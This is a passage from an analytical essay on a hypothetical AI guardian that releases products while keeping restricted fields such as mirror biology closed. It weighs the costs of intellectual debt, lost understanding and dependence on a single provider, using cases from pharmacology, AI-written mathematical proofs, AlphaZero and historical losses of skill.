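Estimates of how many drugs lack an explanation vary a good deal. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) starts from two earlier estimates, that 7 per cent of approved drugs had no known target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on) and that up to 18 per cent lacked a well-defined mechanism. The team took 1,382 approved drugs from a standard database and, after setting aside special cases such as ointments, found 78 without a known target. Because similar molecules often act on the same target, they used a computer program to compare these drugs with substances known to act on more than 2,500 targets. They then searched the scientific literature and found that other scientists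 had already identified most of the missing targets. Only 13 drugs remained unexplained. On a separate worldwide list, the number fell from 352, about a quarter of the list, to around 40.

Scientists had therefore already found many of the missing explanations, but nobody had updated the records. In at least one case, the recorded explanation was wrong. Pharmacologists accepted that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, worked by blocking two kinds of receptor. When the team tested it, the drug had little effect on either, but it did act on a dopamine receptor that is a known target for treating nausea.

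Regulators still approve some drugs without a clear understanding of how they work. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of 583 new American approvals (8.4 per cent) and 12 of 424 European ones (2.8 per cent). They used their own classification and counted vaccines and diagnostic agents as well as ordinary drugs, so their figures do not show whether intellectual debt has grown since 2012.

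Even a known target may explain only part of what a drug does. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023), a review of about 32,000 articles and patents, concluded that only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs came from tests against a chosen target, and that even these drugs owe some of their effects to other mechanisms. Metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, but how it works is still unclear, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*.

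### Why the debts compound

Doctors can manage one unexplained drug by watching the patients who take it, but many such drugs are harder to manage because they may interact. A collection of n products contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 4,000 approved drugs, which make about 8 million pairs. The guardian's 10,000 products would make nearly 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Any of the pairs might interact, and might also leak information. Zittrain writes that the number of tests must grow exponentially, which is correct if testers have to consider groups of every size, but the number of pairs grows more slowly.

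Nobody could run a trial of each pair, because at 1,000 volunteers per pair the trials would need 50 billion people, about six times the world's population. Even then, by the 3/n rule, each trial could miss a harm that affects fewer than 3 people in 1,000.

Monitoring ordinary patients would reveal little about most pairs of the guardian's products. If 100 million people each took five of them, each person would be trying ten pairs, so the average pair would have only 20 users. Even if all 20 stayed well, the pair might still harm as many as 1 in 7 people who take it. In practice most patients would take the popular combinations, so doctors would learn a lot about those and almost nothing about the rest.

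The problem becomes manageable when researchers know the mechanisms, because they can work out which pairs to suspect. In the 1980s many people took terfenadine for hay fever. A liver enzyme normally breaks it down, but the antifungal drug ketoconazole blocks that enzyme. Some patients who took both built up so much terfenadine in their blood that they developed dangerous heart rhythms. Once pharmacologists understood this, they could suspect every other drug that blocks the enzyme, without waiting for more patients to fall ill. Suppose 200 of the guardian's products block an enzyme and 300 others are broken down by it. That gives 60,000 suspicious pairs, and for that enzyme testers can ignore nearly all of the other 50 million.

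They could also draw up this list without the guardian's help by testing each product against the enzyme in a laboratory. That takes 10,000 simple tests, and researchers could do the same for every enzyme known to open science. But if two products interacted through a process that only the restricted field had discovered, nobody outside that field would know what to test for.

Products can interact badly even when each one is simple and works as intended. Zittrain tells how, in 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies listed on Amazon for $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a round, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in 41 rounds. Eisen could work out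 the cause from a few days' prices because both rules were simple multiplication. The guardian's customers would rarely be able to trace a bad interaction this way, because they would not know how its products work.

### What goes wrong without an explanation

Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises even though she has one of the guardian's insulin implants. The pump may have jammed, the program may have misjudged a meal, or a new medicine may be interfering. A doctor who understood the implant could test each possibility, but one who didn't could only replace it and hope that helped. Diagnosis can be slow even when people have full access to the system. In 2012 a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and the bank's staff took days to work out what had gone wrong and repair the records.

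People would also find it hard to adapt a product to new conditions. Zittrain's example is a Google image-recognition system that was very accurate on ordinary photographs. MIT students changed a picture of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, and the system identified it as guacamole. Its long record of correct answers had not revealed this weakness, and even its builders could not say how it recognised a cat.

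The most serious loss is advance warning that a product is about to become unsafe. Suppose one of the guardian's drugs is harmless only because a mineral in drinking water binds to a poisonous by-product. For twenty years no patient has any trouble. Then a city switches to a water source that lacks the mineral. Someone who understood the drug could warn the city before the switch, whereas people who had only tested it as a black box would learn of the danger after patients fell ill.

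Good monitoring can make up for some of this. Anaesthesia became much safer during the twentieth century, although researchers still disagree about how anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. Doctors learned what dose to give and began to measure the patient's oxygen continuously. But they could do this because they understood breathing and circulation, and knew what a falling oxygen level meant. A guardian that kept knowledge of ordinary physiology public would preserve this protection, at least against harms that appear during monitoring.

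### A debt that research may not repay

The guardian knows how its products work but refuses to explain them. They still have an advantage over metformin, because people can ask the guardian for help. It could examine all 50 million pairs itself and tell pharmacists which to avoid. It could also diagnose the patient's implant and warn the city about its water. In these respects its customers would be more like airline passengers than like the people who took aspirin in 1930, except that passengers can consult more than one engineer.

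But warnings, like recalls, could reveal what the guardian wants to hide. Pharmacologists already use similar side effects as a clue that two drugs share a target. A complete list of dangerous combinations would give them similar clues about 10,000 products at once. The guardian would reveal less if it answered only when a doctor asked about a particular patient.

The larger drawback is that people could not reduce the debt by finding out how the products work. Vane was free to study aspirin, and Gregori-Puigjané's team needed only a computer, a library and some laboratory tests to explain previously unexplained drugs. If a drug's mechanism belonged to a restricted field, the guardian would have to prevent this kind of work. Each new product would add to the debt, and the only way to reduce it would be to give up products.

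Zittrain's remedy is a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on answers they cannot explain, so that researchers can work on explaining the most dangerous ones first. People could keep such a register of the guardian's products without learning any secrets, and a hospital could use it to see how many of its treatments would be in doubt if one product failed. But the register could not guide research in the restricted field, because outsiders would not be allowed to do any.

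### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Defenders of product-only release can reply that people have always used things before they understood them. The standard example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built one to pump water out of a coal mine in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a science of heat and work. If people had waited for explanations, they would have gone without engines, vaccination and much else.

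The example shows that taking on intellectual debt can be worthwhile, but the engines also led people to the science. In the 1760s James Watt was repairing a model of a Newcomen engine when he noticed how much steam it used. He worked out that it wasted most of the steam by cooling and reheating the same cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate chamber where the steam could condense. He could do this because he was able to take the machine apart and measure it. The French engineer Sadi Carnot later asked how much work any engine could get from a given amount of heat. In 1824 he published his answer, that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> of its heat into work, where T<sub>h</sub> and T<sub>c</sub> are the temperatures of its hot and cold parts, measured from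 absolute zero. With cooling water at 20°C, the limit is about 21 per cent for steam at 100°C and about 35 per cent for steam at 180°C, so engineers could see why hotter steam was worth the trouble.

A guardian would have to stop both Watt and Carnot if engines belonged to a restricted field. It could make up for the loss of Watt's work by supplying a better engine. Carnot's work would be harder to replace, because the science that grew out of his question also applies to refrigerators, chemical reactions and living cells. Withholding a theory that general would hold back many harmless fields, while much less would be lost by withholding one that applied only to mirror bacteria.

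### AI results that people do not yet understand

AI has recently begun to produce results faster than people can explain them. Some of this intellectual debt is mild. Around the end of 2024, a group led by engineers at Princeton reported using AI to design components for wireless chips. The layouts looked almost random, and the engineers could not explain why they worked. But they knew the physical laws governing such components, so they could simulate a design, then build and measure it.

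AI can also help reduce intellectual debt. In 2025 researchers at McMaster University and MIT described enterololin, an antibiotic that attacks certain gut bacteria and leaves most others alone. An AI model predicted which bacterial proteins the drug blocks. The researchers then grew bacteria that resisted the drug and found mutations in the genes for those proteins. With such help, people might explain ordinary drugs much sooner than they explained aspirin. The same tools would make it harder for a guardian to keep a mechanism secret.

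The clearest cases of results without understanding come from mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person can follow it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it might advance the field after "some serious re-writing". The essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as far as anyone knew that month, nobody had read the proof in full, and it warns of future proofs too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

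A larger case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

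Before such programs, mathematicians had to understand a proof to check it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes this understanding as a by-product of checking, and argues that machine checking removes the need for it. More encouragingly, the paper reports that mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, found its sketches useful for understanding the problems, even when the sketches failed.

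Researchers have started to measure why AI proofs are hard to follow. A mathematician who proves a useful fact once and cites it ten times saves nine repetitions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares formal proofs with versions that don't reuse results in this way. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, against 73 per cent in mathlib, a large library of proofs by human mathematicians. Among proofs that used no automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models proved propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, and compares which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones, and differences were more likely for more complex propositions. These findings describe present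 systems, and *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that AI will become considerably better at explaining its proofs.

A verified proof can also prove the wrong thing. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that if someone forgets to exclude zero when translating the theorem into code, an AI could produce a valid proof that the coded version is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A milder mismatch occurred with Navier–Stokes. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Outsiders could discover the mismatch only because OpenAI had published both the code and the paper.

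Intellectual debt is safer in mathematics than in medicine. A theorem stays true wherever people use it and whatever other theorems they combine it with, but a drug may become unsafe when people take it with other drugs or in a new country. The mathematical cases are therefore good evidence that people can get correct results without understanding them, but weak evidence about how much this would harm a guardian's patients.

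OpenAI's handling of one mathematical result comes closer to the guardian's policy. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then other mathematicians have the claim without the proof, much as a guardian's customers would have its products without the research. But five people can read this proof, other mathematicians expect to see it eventually, and anyone is free to look for another proof.

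## What people lose when they no longer understand

The mathematicians waiting to see the Yang–Mills proof want more than the bare result. Premise 2 of the case for product-only release is that most of the benefit of a restricted field lies in products people can use without understanding them. But people also want understanding because it leads to further discoveries, is worth having for its own sake, and is necessary for judging a technology and deciding how to govern it. Medicines that nobody can explain also cause practical problems.

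### What a clock can teach

Christiaan Huygens, who designed the first working pendulum clock in 1656, later found that the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is approximately T = 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. In *The Noetic Approach*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses this formula to illustrate understanding, which he defines as grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what something does and does not depend on. A clockmaker can work out from the formula that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that the weight at the end makes no significant difference.

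In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, and found that it lost about two and a half minutes a day. Newton later used this as evidence that gravity is weaker there and that the Earth bulges at the equator. If a guardian had given Richer a sealed clock that corrected itself, he would have had the right time but would not have found this evidence about the Earth.

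Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, treats understanding as a skill. On his account, scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed box must raise the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. This skill lets scientists guess where to look next. People who can only ask a guardian get better answers, but they have to think of the questions without that skill.

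A guardian would not need Richer's clock to find out the shape of the Earth, so human discoveries would matter less for human welfare than they do now. They would still matter in areas the guardian overlooked.

People can also understand something partly. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that a model can give understanding even if it is strictly false. The ideal gas model ignores collisions between molecules but still explains much about real gases. A guardian might therefore offer doctors a simplified account of a cure that leaves out whatever a weapon maker would need. But an account good enough to predict a drug's effects might also be good enough to help someone design a poison.

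### Knowledge or understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether science progresses by gaining knowledge or understanding. In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Dellsén (2016) replies in *Scientific Progress* that science progresses when scientists grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. The disagreement matters for premise 2 because successful trials would give a guardian's customers a lot of knowledge without any explanations.

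Knowledge can grow without understanding. Between 2000 and 2009 the divorce rate in Maine closely followed the consumption of margarine. Someone who learns this knows something new but, as Dellsén points out, understands neither margarine nor divorce any better. He uses the example against the view that science progresses by getting closer to the truth, but it is also a problem for Bird. Understanding can also grow without any new theory, as when Newton's theory explained Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Bird can answer this case because he thinks that understanding something means knowing the causes, processes or laws that brought it about, so on his view astronomers who followed Newton's explanation gained knowledge too.

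Bird's and Dellsén's accounts of scientific progress disagree less about a guardian than they first seem to. On both, a guardian that hides why a drug works holds back progress. Bird would still count each successful trial as a small gain, and Dellsén might too, since his article treats reliable prediction as partial understanding. Someone who can forecast the weather from various barometer readings understands a little about the weather, and a doctor who can predict which patients will recover understands a little about the drug.

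In his later work, Dellsén takes the stricter view that science progresses only when public information enables people to understand more, so secret results do not count. By that standard, the guardian could work out all of mirror biology without advancing science. But Dellsén excludes secret results because he does not want a theory of progress to encourage secrecy, and his main example is companies that hide research from competitors. That reason is much weaker when publication could lead to millions of deaths. People might accept less scientific progress, in his sense, for safety.

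If understanding is the aim of science, it has some value even when nobody uses it. Plenty of people read about black holes without expecting to benefit. How much they lose when a guardian closes a field depends on the subject. Few would miss the details of how a mirror peptide kills a bacterium, but many would be sorry never to learn how life began if a cautious guardian closed that field too.

### Chiang's metahumans

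In June 2000 *Nature* published *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story by Ted Chiang written as an editorial. In the story, no one has submitted original research to the journal for twenty-five years. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, have taken science beyond what ordinary people can follow. They share their findings by a digital transfer that works only with their brains, and journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

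Some human scientists have given up. The rest practise what the story calls hermeneutics, the interpretation of metahuman work. One group deciphers the translated papers. Another takes metahuman devices apart, hoping to learn their physical principles rather than make rival products. A third observes metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert that gives off a puzzling pattern of neutrinos. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman device, and they cannot explain how it works.

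Critics in the story call interpreting metahuman research a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. The editors answer that the comparison would be more apt if humans and metahumans were competing, which they are not. They add that interpretation increases human knowledge just as original research does, and that people may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people upgrade their minds gradually.

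A guardian would have to prevent all of this in a restricted field. It would publish no papers and hide its laboratory. The closure is meant to stop people from taking its devices apart to learn their principles, which is the main consolation of Chiang's scientists. In this respect people would be worse off than the humans in the story, though their medicines might be just as good.

The missed therapy is a weaker objection to a guardian than to the metahumans, who know little about ordinary people's concerns. An aligned guardian would look for such therapies. It might still miss some, but people who noticed an unexpected benefit of one of its products could report it, as doctors did with minoxidil.

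The guardian could still outpace human scientists in the fields it left open. They would then be much like Chiang's scientists, free to read its papers and examine its devices. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, the theoretical physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons says this is closer to ordinary science than it sounds. He calculates the probabilities of particle collisions, and he often gets a formula by an old, slow method, then searches it for patterns that suggest a quicker one. He says the old method already contains every pattern he finds, but not in a form that anyone can use.

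His example supports a reply to critics of product-only release, which is that learning what another mind knows may be worth as much as discovering it. That seems right for everyone except the discoverer. Students today understand thermodynamics no less because Carnot got there first. But they can learn it because somebody wrote it down and explained it. The guardian would not teach people what it knew in restricted fields, so the reply applies only to open fields.

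### Teaching chess champions

Even in an open field, the guardian's knowledge might be too strange for people to learn. The best evidence that some machine knowledge is teachable comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its internal workings (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

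Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program had and people lacked. AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, and the team treated a concept as a direction in the space of those lists. They started from positions where AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. They then looked for a vector v that gave the chosen line at least as high a score as the rejected one at every move. In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, subject to

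v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the program's numbers for the chosen and rejected lines. Keeping the sum small forces most entries towards zero, so that the concept contains as little irrelevant material as possible.

Most of the vectors the team found were useless for teaching. The team tested them on earlier, weaker versions of AlphaZero and kept a concept only if a student that did not know it could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe those concepts better than grandmasters' games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

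Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each was given three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Out of 12 puzzles, one grandmaster went from 0 to 5 correct, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

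In one puzzle the grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that slightly weakened the black king's defences, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness later let AlphaZero give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, valued at six together, and still have the better position. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

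Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They had only four players, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games would have helped separate these effects. Chess also suits such lessons unusually well because an engine can check every answer. A biologist who learned a guardian's ideas would have to test them in a laboratory, and most biologists are less expert in their field than world champions are in chess.

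The study also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. The grandmasters learned from about four worked examples per concept, and even the researchers found it hard to put the concepts into words. If experts can learn an idea from examples without anyone stating it, a guardian that releases a family of related drugs might unintentionally teach chemists the principle behind them.

### What the sick would choose

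Most patients could not explain how any of their medicines work, so defenders of the policy can say that patients would lose little. For individual patients that is nearly right, because they already rely on experts. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, *Nature*, 2024) uses the term "community of knowledge" for a group whose members benefit from one another's expertise. Patients would still belong to such a community under a guardian, but the guardian would be its only expert on some subjects.

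People might not notice that they understand less. Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, describe experiments in which participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon more highly after learning that scientists understood it, although they had no reason to. People who search the internet for explanations also overestimate their own understanding. Patients who knew that a guardian understood their treatment might therefore feel that medicine as a whole was well understood, and see less reason to keep up the parts of it that people can still study.

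A stronger reply is that a cure is worth more to the sick than an explanation. Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria does. If people refused a guardian's cure and spent thirty years finding one they understood, 18 million would die in the meantime. It is hard to see how understanding the cure could be worth that many deaths, and even someone who values knowledge highly for its own sake would probably not ask strangers to die for it.

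This reply settles the matter for urgent medicines, but not for everything a guardian might make. An unexplained alloy that makes aeroplanes 5 per cent lighter would save some fuel, but a society might reasonably prefer to keep metallurgy open and wait for its own engineers to develop one. The reply also does not help where people want the explanation itself.

### Fields next door

If mirror biology were the only field closed to people, they could still study nearly everything else, and most of what they value about understanding would survive. But fields share methods and theories. In the 1960s, biologists studying why some bacteria resist viruses that kill others found that the resistant bacteria make enzymes that cut up viral DNA. Other biologists later used such enzymes to cut and join genes. Microbes altered with these techniques now make insulin for millions of diabetics, though the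 original research was not aimed at treating diabetes.

Closing some fields of research could hold back the others, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose biology has 20 fields, and each discovery draws on three other fields chosen at random. If the guardian closes two fields, the chance that a discovery in one of the other 18 has all three sources open is (17 × 16 × 15)/(19 × 18 × 17), or about 70 per cent. About 30 per cent of the discoveries in those 18 fields would therefore lack something they needed. In reality the links between fields are not random, so closing a field that few others draw on would do much less harm than this, and closing one that they all draw on would do more.

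The guardian could make up for some of the loss by releasing tools. If it had closed the study of bacterial viruses, it could still have released the DNA-cutting enzymes that came from it, and geneticists could have used them without knowing why bacteria make them. Ideas are harder to replace. An immunologist who wants to know how immune cells recognise bacteria might learn a lot from exposing the cells to mirror molecules, because what they fail to recognise shows what they normally rely on. If the guardian closed all work with mirror molecules, she would lose that experiment even though her own field remained open.

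The First World War, and the boycott of German scientists that followed, cut many researchers off from leading work abroad. This provides a partial test of what happens when scientists lose access to other people's work. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on foreign research with those who had relied on research at home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. The test is only partial because wartime scientists had no superintelligence to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but a guardian AI could not fill the gaps it was deliberately keeping.

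Messeri and Crockett worry that heavy reliance on AI tools could narrow science in a related way. They compare it to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Scientists tend to ask the questions that their tools can answer. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, for example, researchers used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less. Scientists may then believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their tools, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth. Closing a field could have the same effect. A doctor puzzled by a group of patients might never think of a cause that only the restricted field would suggest, and might no longer realise that such causes exist.

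They warn about what might happen with tools that scientists choose to use, but they don't measure it. Some of the evidence they cite is also about human teams, such as the finding that teams whose members think differently solve problems better and produce higher-quality patents. A guardian that ran many versions of itself would get less of this benefit, since the versions might all share a blind spot.

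The effects on training would take longer to appear. Students learn to do research partly by repeating old experiments and asking why they turned out as they did. In subjects next to a restricted field, teachers would sometimes have to withhold the answer, and a generation later their successors might not know it. Some able students would probably choose subjects without such gaps, which would benefit those subjects but leave fewer people working near the restricted field.

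### Deciding whether a field should stay closed

Dellsén writes that policy makers, engineers and medical professionals could not do their jobs without scientific information. A parliament can make some decisions about a technology without knowing any biology, such as whether poor countries should get the guardian's drugs first or how much patients should pay. But to decide whether a field is still too dangerous to reopen, it needs to know how hard a weapon would be to make and how good the defences have become, and politicians normally ask scientists about this.

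Each year there would be fewer scientists to ask. If the youngest people trained in mirror biology were 28 when the guardian closed the field, they would be 68 after forty years, and few would still be working. The kind of skill loss MacKenzie and Spinardi described for nuclear weapons would make a restricted field safer, but it would also leave fewer people who could tell whether the restriction was still necessary.

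Scientists can sometimes judge a danger from outside the field that creates it, as Adamala and colleagues did with mirror bacteria. A parliament reviewing the closure after forty years could consult experts in immunology and ecology, if the guardian had left those subjects open and people had kept studying them.

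## Depending on a single provider

A parliament that took its advice from independent immunologists would still have to get its medicines from the guardian. Under premise 5, people can safely rely on products they can neither explain nor make. They can learn from trials and inspectors whether a product works, but not what will happen if its only maker stops making it.

Single-provider dependence is reliance on one source for goods that nobody else can make, repair or replace. A woman with one of the guardian's insulin implants would need a regular supply of compatible insulin and someone to repair the implant. If the guardian stopped working, she would need other people to learn how to make the implants from scratch. She might also rely on the guardian for protection against dangers that nobody else understood, such as a mirror bacterium in the water supply. Supply, repair, relearning and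 protection can each fail separately, and people have had trouble with each of them before.

### Isotopes that hospitals could not store

Doctors inject patients with technetium-99m, a weakly radioactive tracer, to see how well a heart is pumping or whether a cancer has spread to the bones. Hospitals use it in about 30 million scans a year, according to Physics World's *Medical isotope shortages could become commonplace*. They get it from molybdenum-99, which decays into it. Half of any stock of molybdenum-99 disappears in 66 hours and half of any stock of technetium-99m in six, so nobody can keep a reserve. A delivery that arrives a week late has lost more than four-fifths of its molybdenum-99.

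In 2010 five research reactors, all between 43 and 50 years old, made more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of molybdenum-99, which is used in medical scans. One of them, at Chalk River in Canada, leaked in May 2009 and stayed shut for fifteen months. For about half that time the Dutch reactor at Petten was also closed for repairs. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Medical radioisotopes* says that the shortages of 2009 and 2010 at times reached 70 per cent of world demand, and that supply had become less reliable over the preceding decade because a few ageing reactors and processing plants closed unexpectedly or for longer than planned. Doctors postponed scans or went back to an older tracer that exposed patients to more radiation.

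Hospitals got through such periods because other suppliers could help. During an earlier closure of Petten in 2008, Diagnostic Imaging reported that Europe's other main reactor had also been out of service for maintenance and that one of the region's two processing plants had stopped for repairs. Hospital suppliers used spare output from Canada and South Africa. In 2010 a Polish reactor began making the isotope for the first time. But the reactors are still unreliable. In October 2024 a deformed pipe kept Petten closed and caused another shortage that lasted several weeks.

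Dependence also weakened safety rules. In December 2007 Canada's nuclear regulator kept the Chalk River reactor shut because two of its cooling pumps lacked the required emergency power supply. Parliament voted to restart it anyway, and a few weeks later the government dismissed the regulator's president. According to NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, Dutch authorities later let Petten reopen before it had finished its scheduled maintenance. These may have been reasonable decisions, since patients needed the scans. But a medical regulator who found a possible safety problem with one of the guardian's drugs would face the same pressure, because patients would have no other supplier.

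### Implants without a maker

A product that still works can lose its only source of repairs. The American company Second Sight made an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision by stimulating the retina. More than 350 people had a version of it. The company stopped making the implant in 2019 and, close to bankruptcy, dismissed most of its staff in 2020. People whose implants still worked were left with no one to replace a broken part or adjust the software.

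If the guardian withdrew from a product, no other engineer would know enough to take over. Second Sight's patients could hope that another company would buy the designs, and one eventually took over the business. The guardian would not go bankrupt, though, and it would presumably look after its patients better than Second Sight did.

### Three cases of lost skill

Relearning is harder to arrange than switching suppliers because it depends on people who may no longer exist. In the 670s, Byzantine ships began using Greek fire, a burning liquid that sailors pumped through tubes at enemy vessels. In the tenth century, the emperor Constantine VII told his son to refuse every foreign request for it and to say that an angel had revealed the recipe and forbidden anyone to make it outside Constantinople. Secrecy worked well against the empire's enemies. Bulgarian soldiers captured 36 of the tubes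 and a supply of the liquid in 812, but no record shows that they used them.

The Byzantines seem to have stopped using Greek fire by 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople. Only a few people knew the recipe, which made it easier to protect but also easier to lose, and some historians think they died without passing it on. Others think the empire lost the territory that supplied its crude oil, which was probably the main ingredient. Nobody today knows the exact recipe.

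The United States had to relearn how to make a classified warhead material within a generation of first producing it. The material, code-named Fogbank, is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. American factories made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began to refurbish the W76 in the 2000s, it needed more. Fox News quotes a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The problems cost $69 million, according to GAO, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

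Better records might not have been enough. Engineers eventually found that Fogbank needed an impurity that came from a substance in the original ingredients. Modern cleaning removed that substance. Fogbank's makers in the 1980s apparently didn't realise that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded that it did. Once the new team understood this, it could control the quality better than the original makers had. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA says the new material is "as good as, if not better than, the original".

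The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the delay shows bad management rather than a loss of expertise, because NNSA had prepared a plan for this risk and failed to carry it out. That seems fair, and it limits what the case can show about the guardian. NNSA still had weapons laboratories, old documents and a sample of what it was trying to make. People trying to replace a product from a restricted field might have only the sample.

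The longest-running case is much more disputed. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that over the next 8,000 years its people lost a series of valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, nets, barbed spears and cold-weather clothing. He explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person on the island. Most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few lucky or inventive ones do better. The average skill changes in each generation by

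Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, β is how widely learners' results vary, and N is the number of learners. With more learners, it is more likely that at least one will match or surpass the teacher. Skill holds steady or improves only if N is at least e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, that is about 620 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it is about 4,550. An island with 4,000 people would keep the simple skill and slowly lose the hard one. *Demography*, a chapter of an online guide to modelling cultural evolution, draws out the same contrast between simple skills that persist and complex ones that decay.

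Vaesen objects in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how carefully they choose whom to copy. If most people learned from a parent instead of from the best craftsman on the island, population size would hardly matter. Other researchers doubt that population size explains the archaeological record, in Tasmania or elsewhere. The Tasmanians may also have given up some tools because they no longer needed them.

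The model is therefore weak evidence about Tasmania, but it points to an easily overlooked risk. Besides lacking the skills of a restricted field from the start, people could lose ordinary skills that the guardian's products make unnecessary. If its mirror peptides cured every bacterial infection, few chemists would develop or manufacture old-fashioned antibiotics, and after eighty years there might be only a few dozen such chemists left. If the guardian then stopped, doctors would have neither the new drugs nor the old ones.

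### When stopping is worse than never starting

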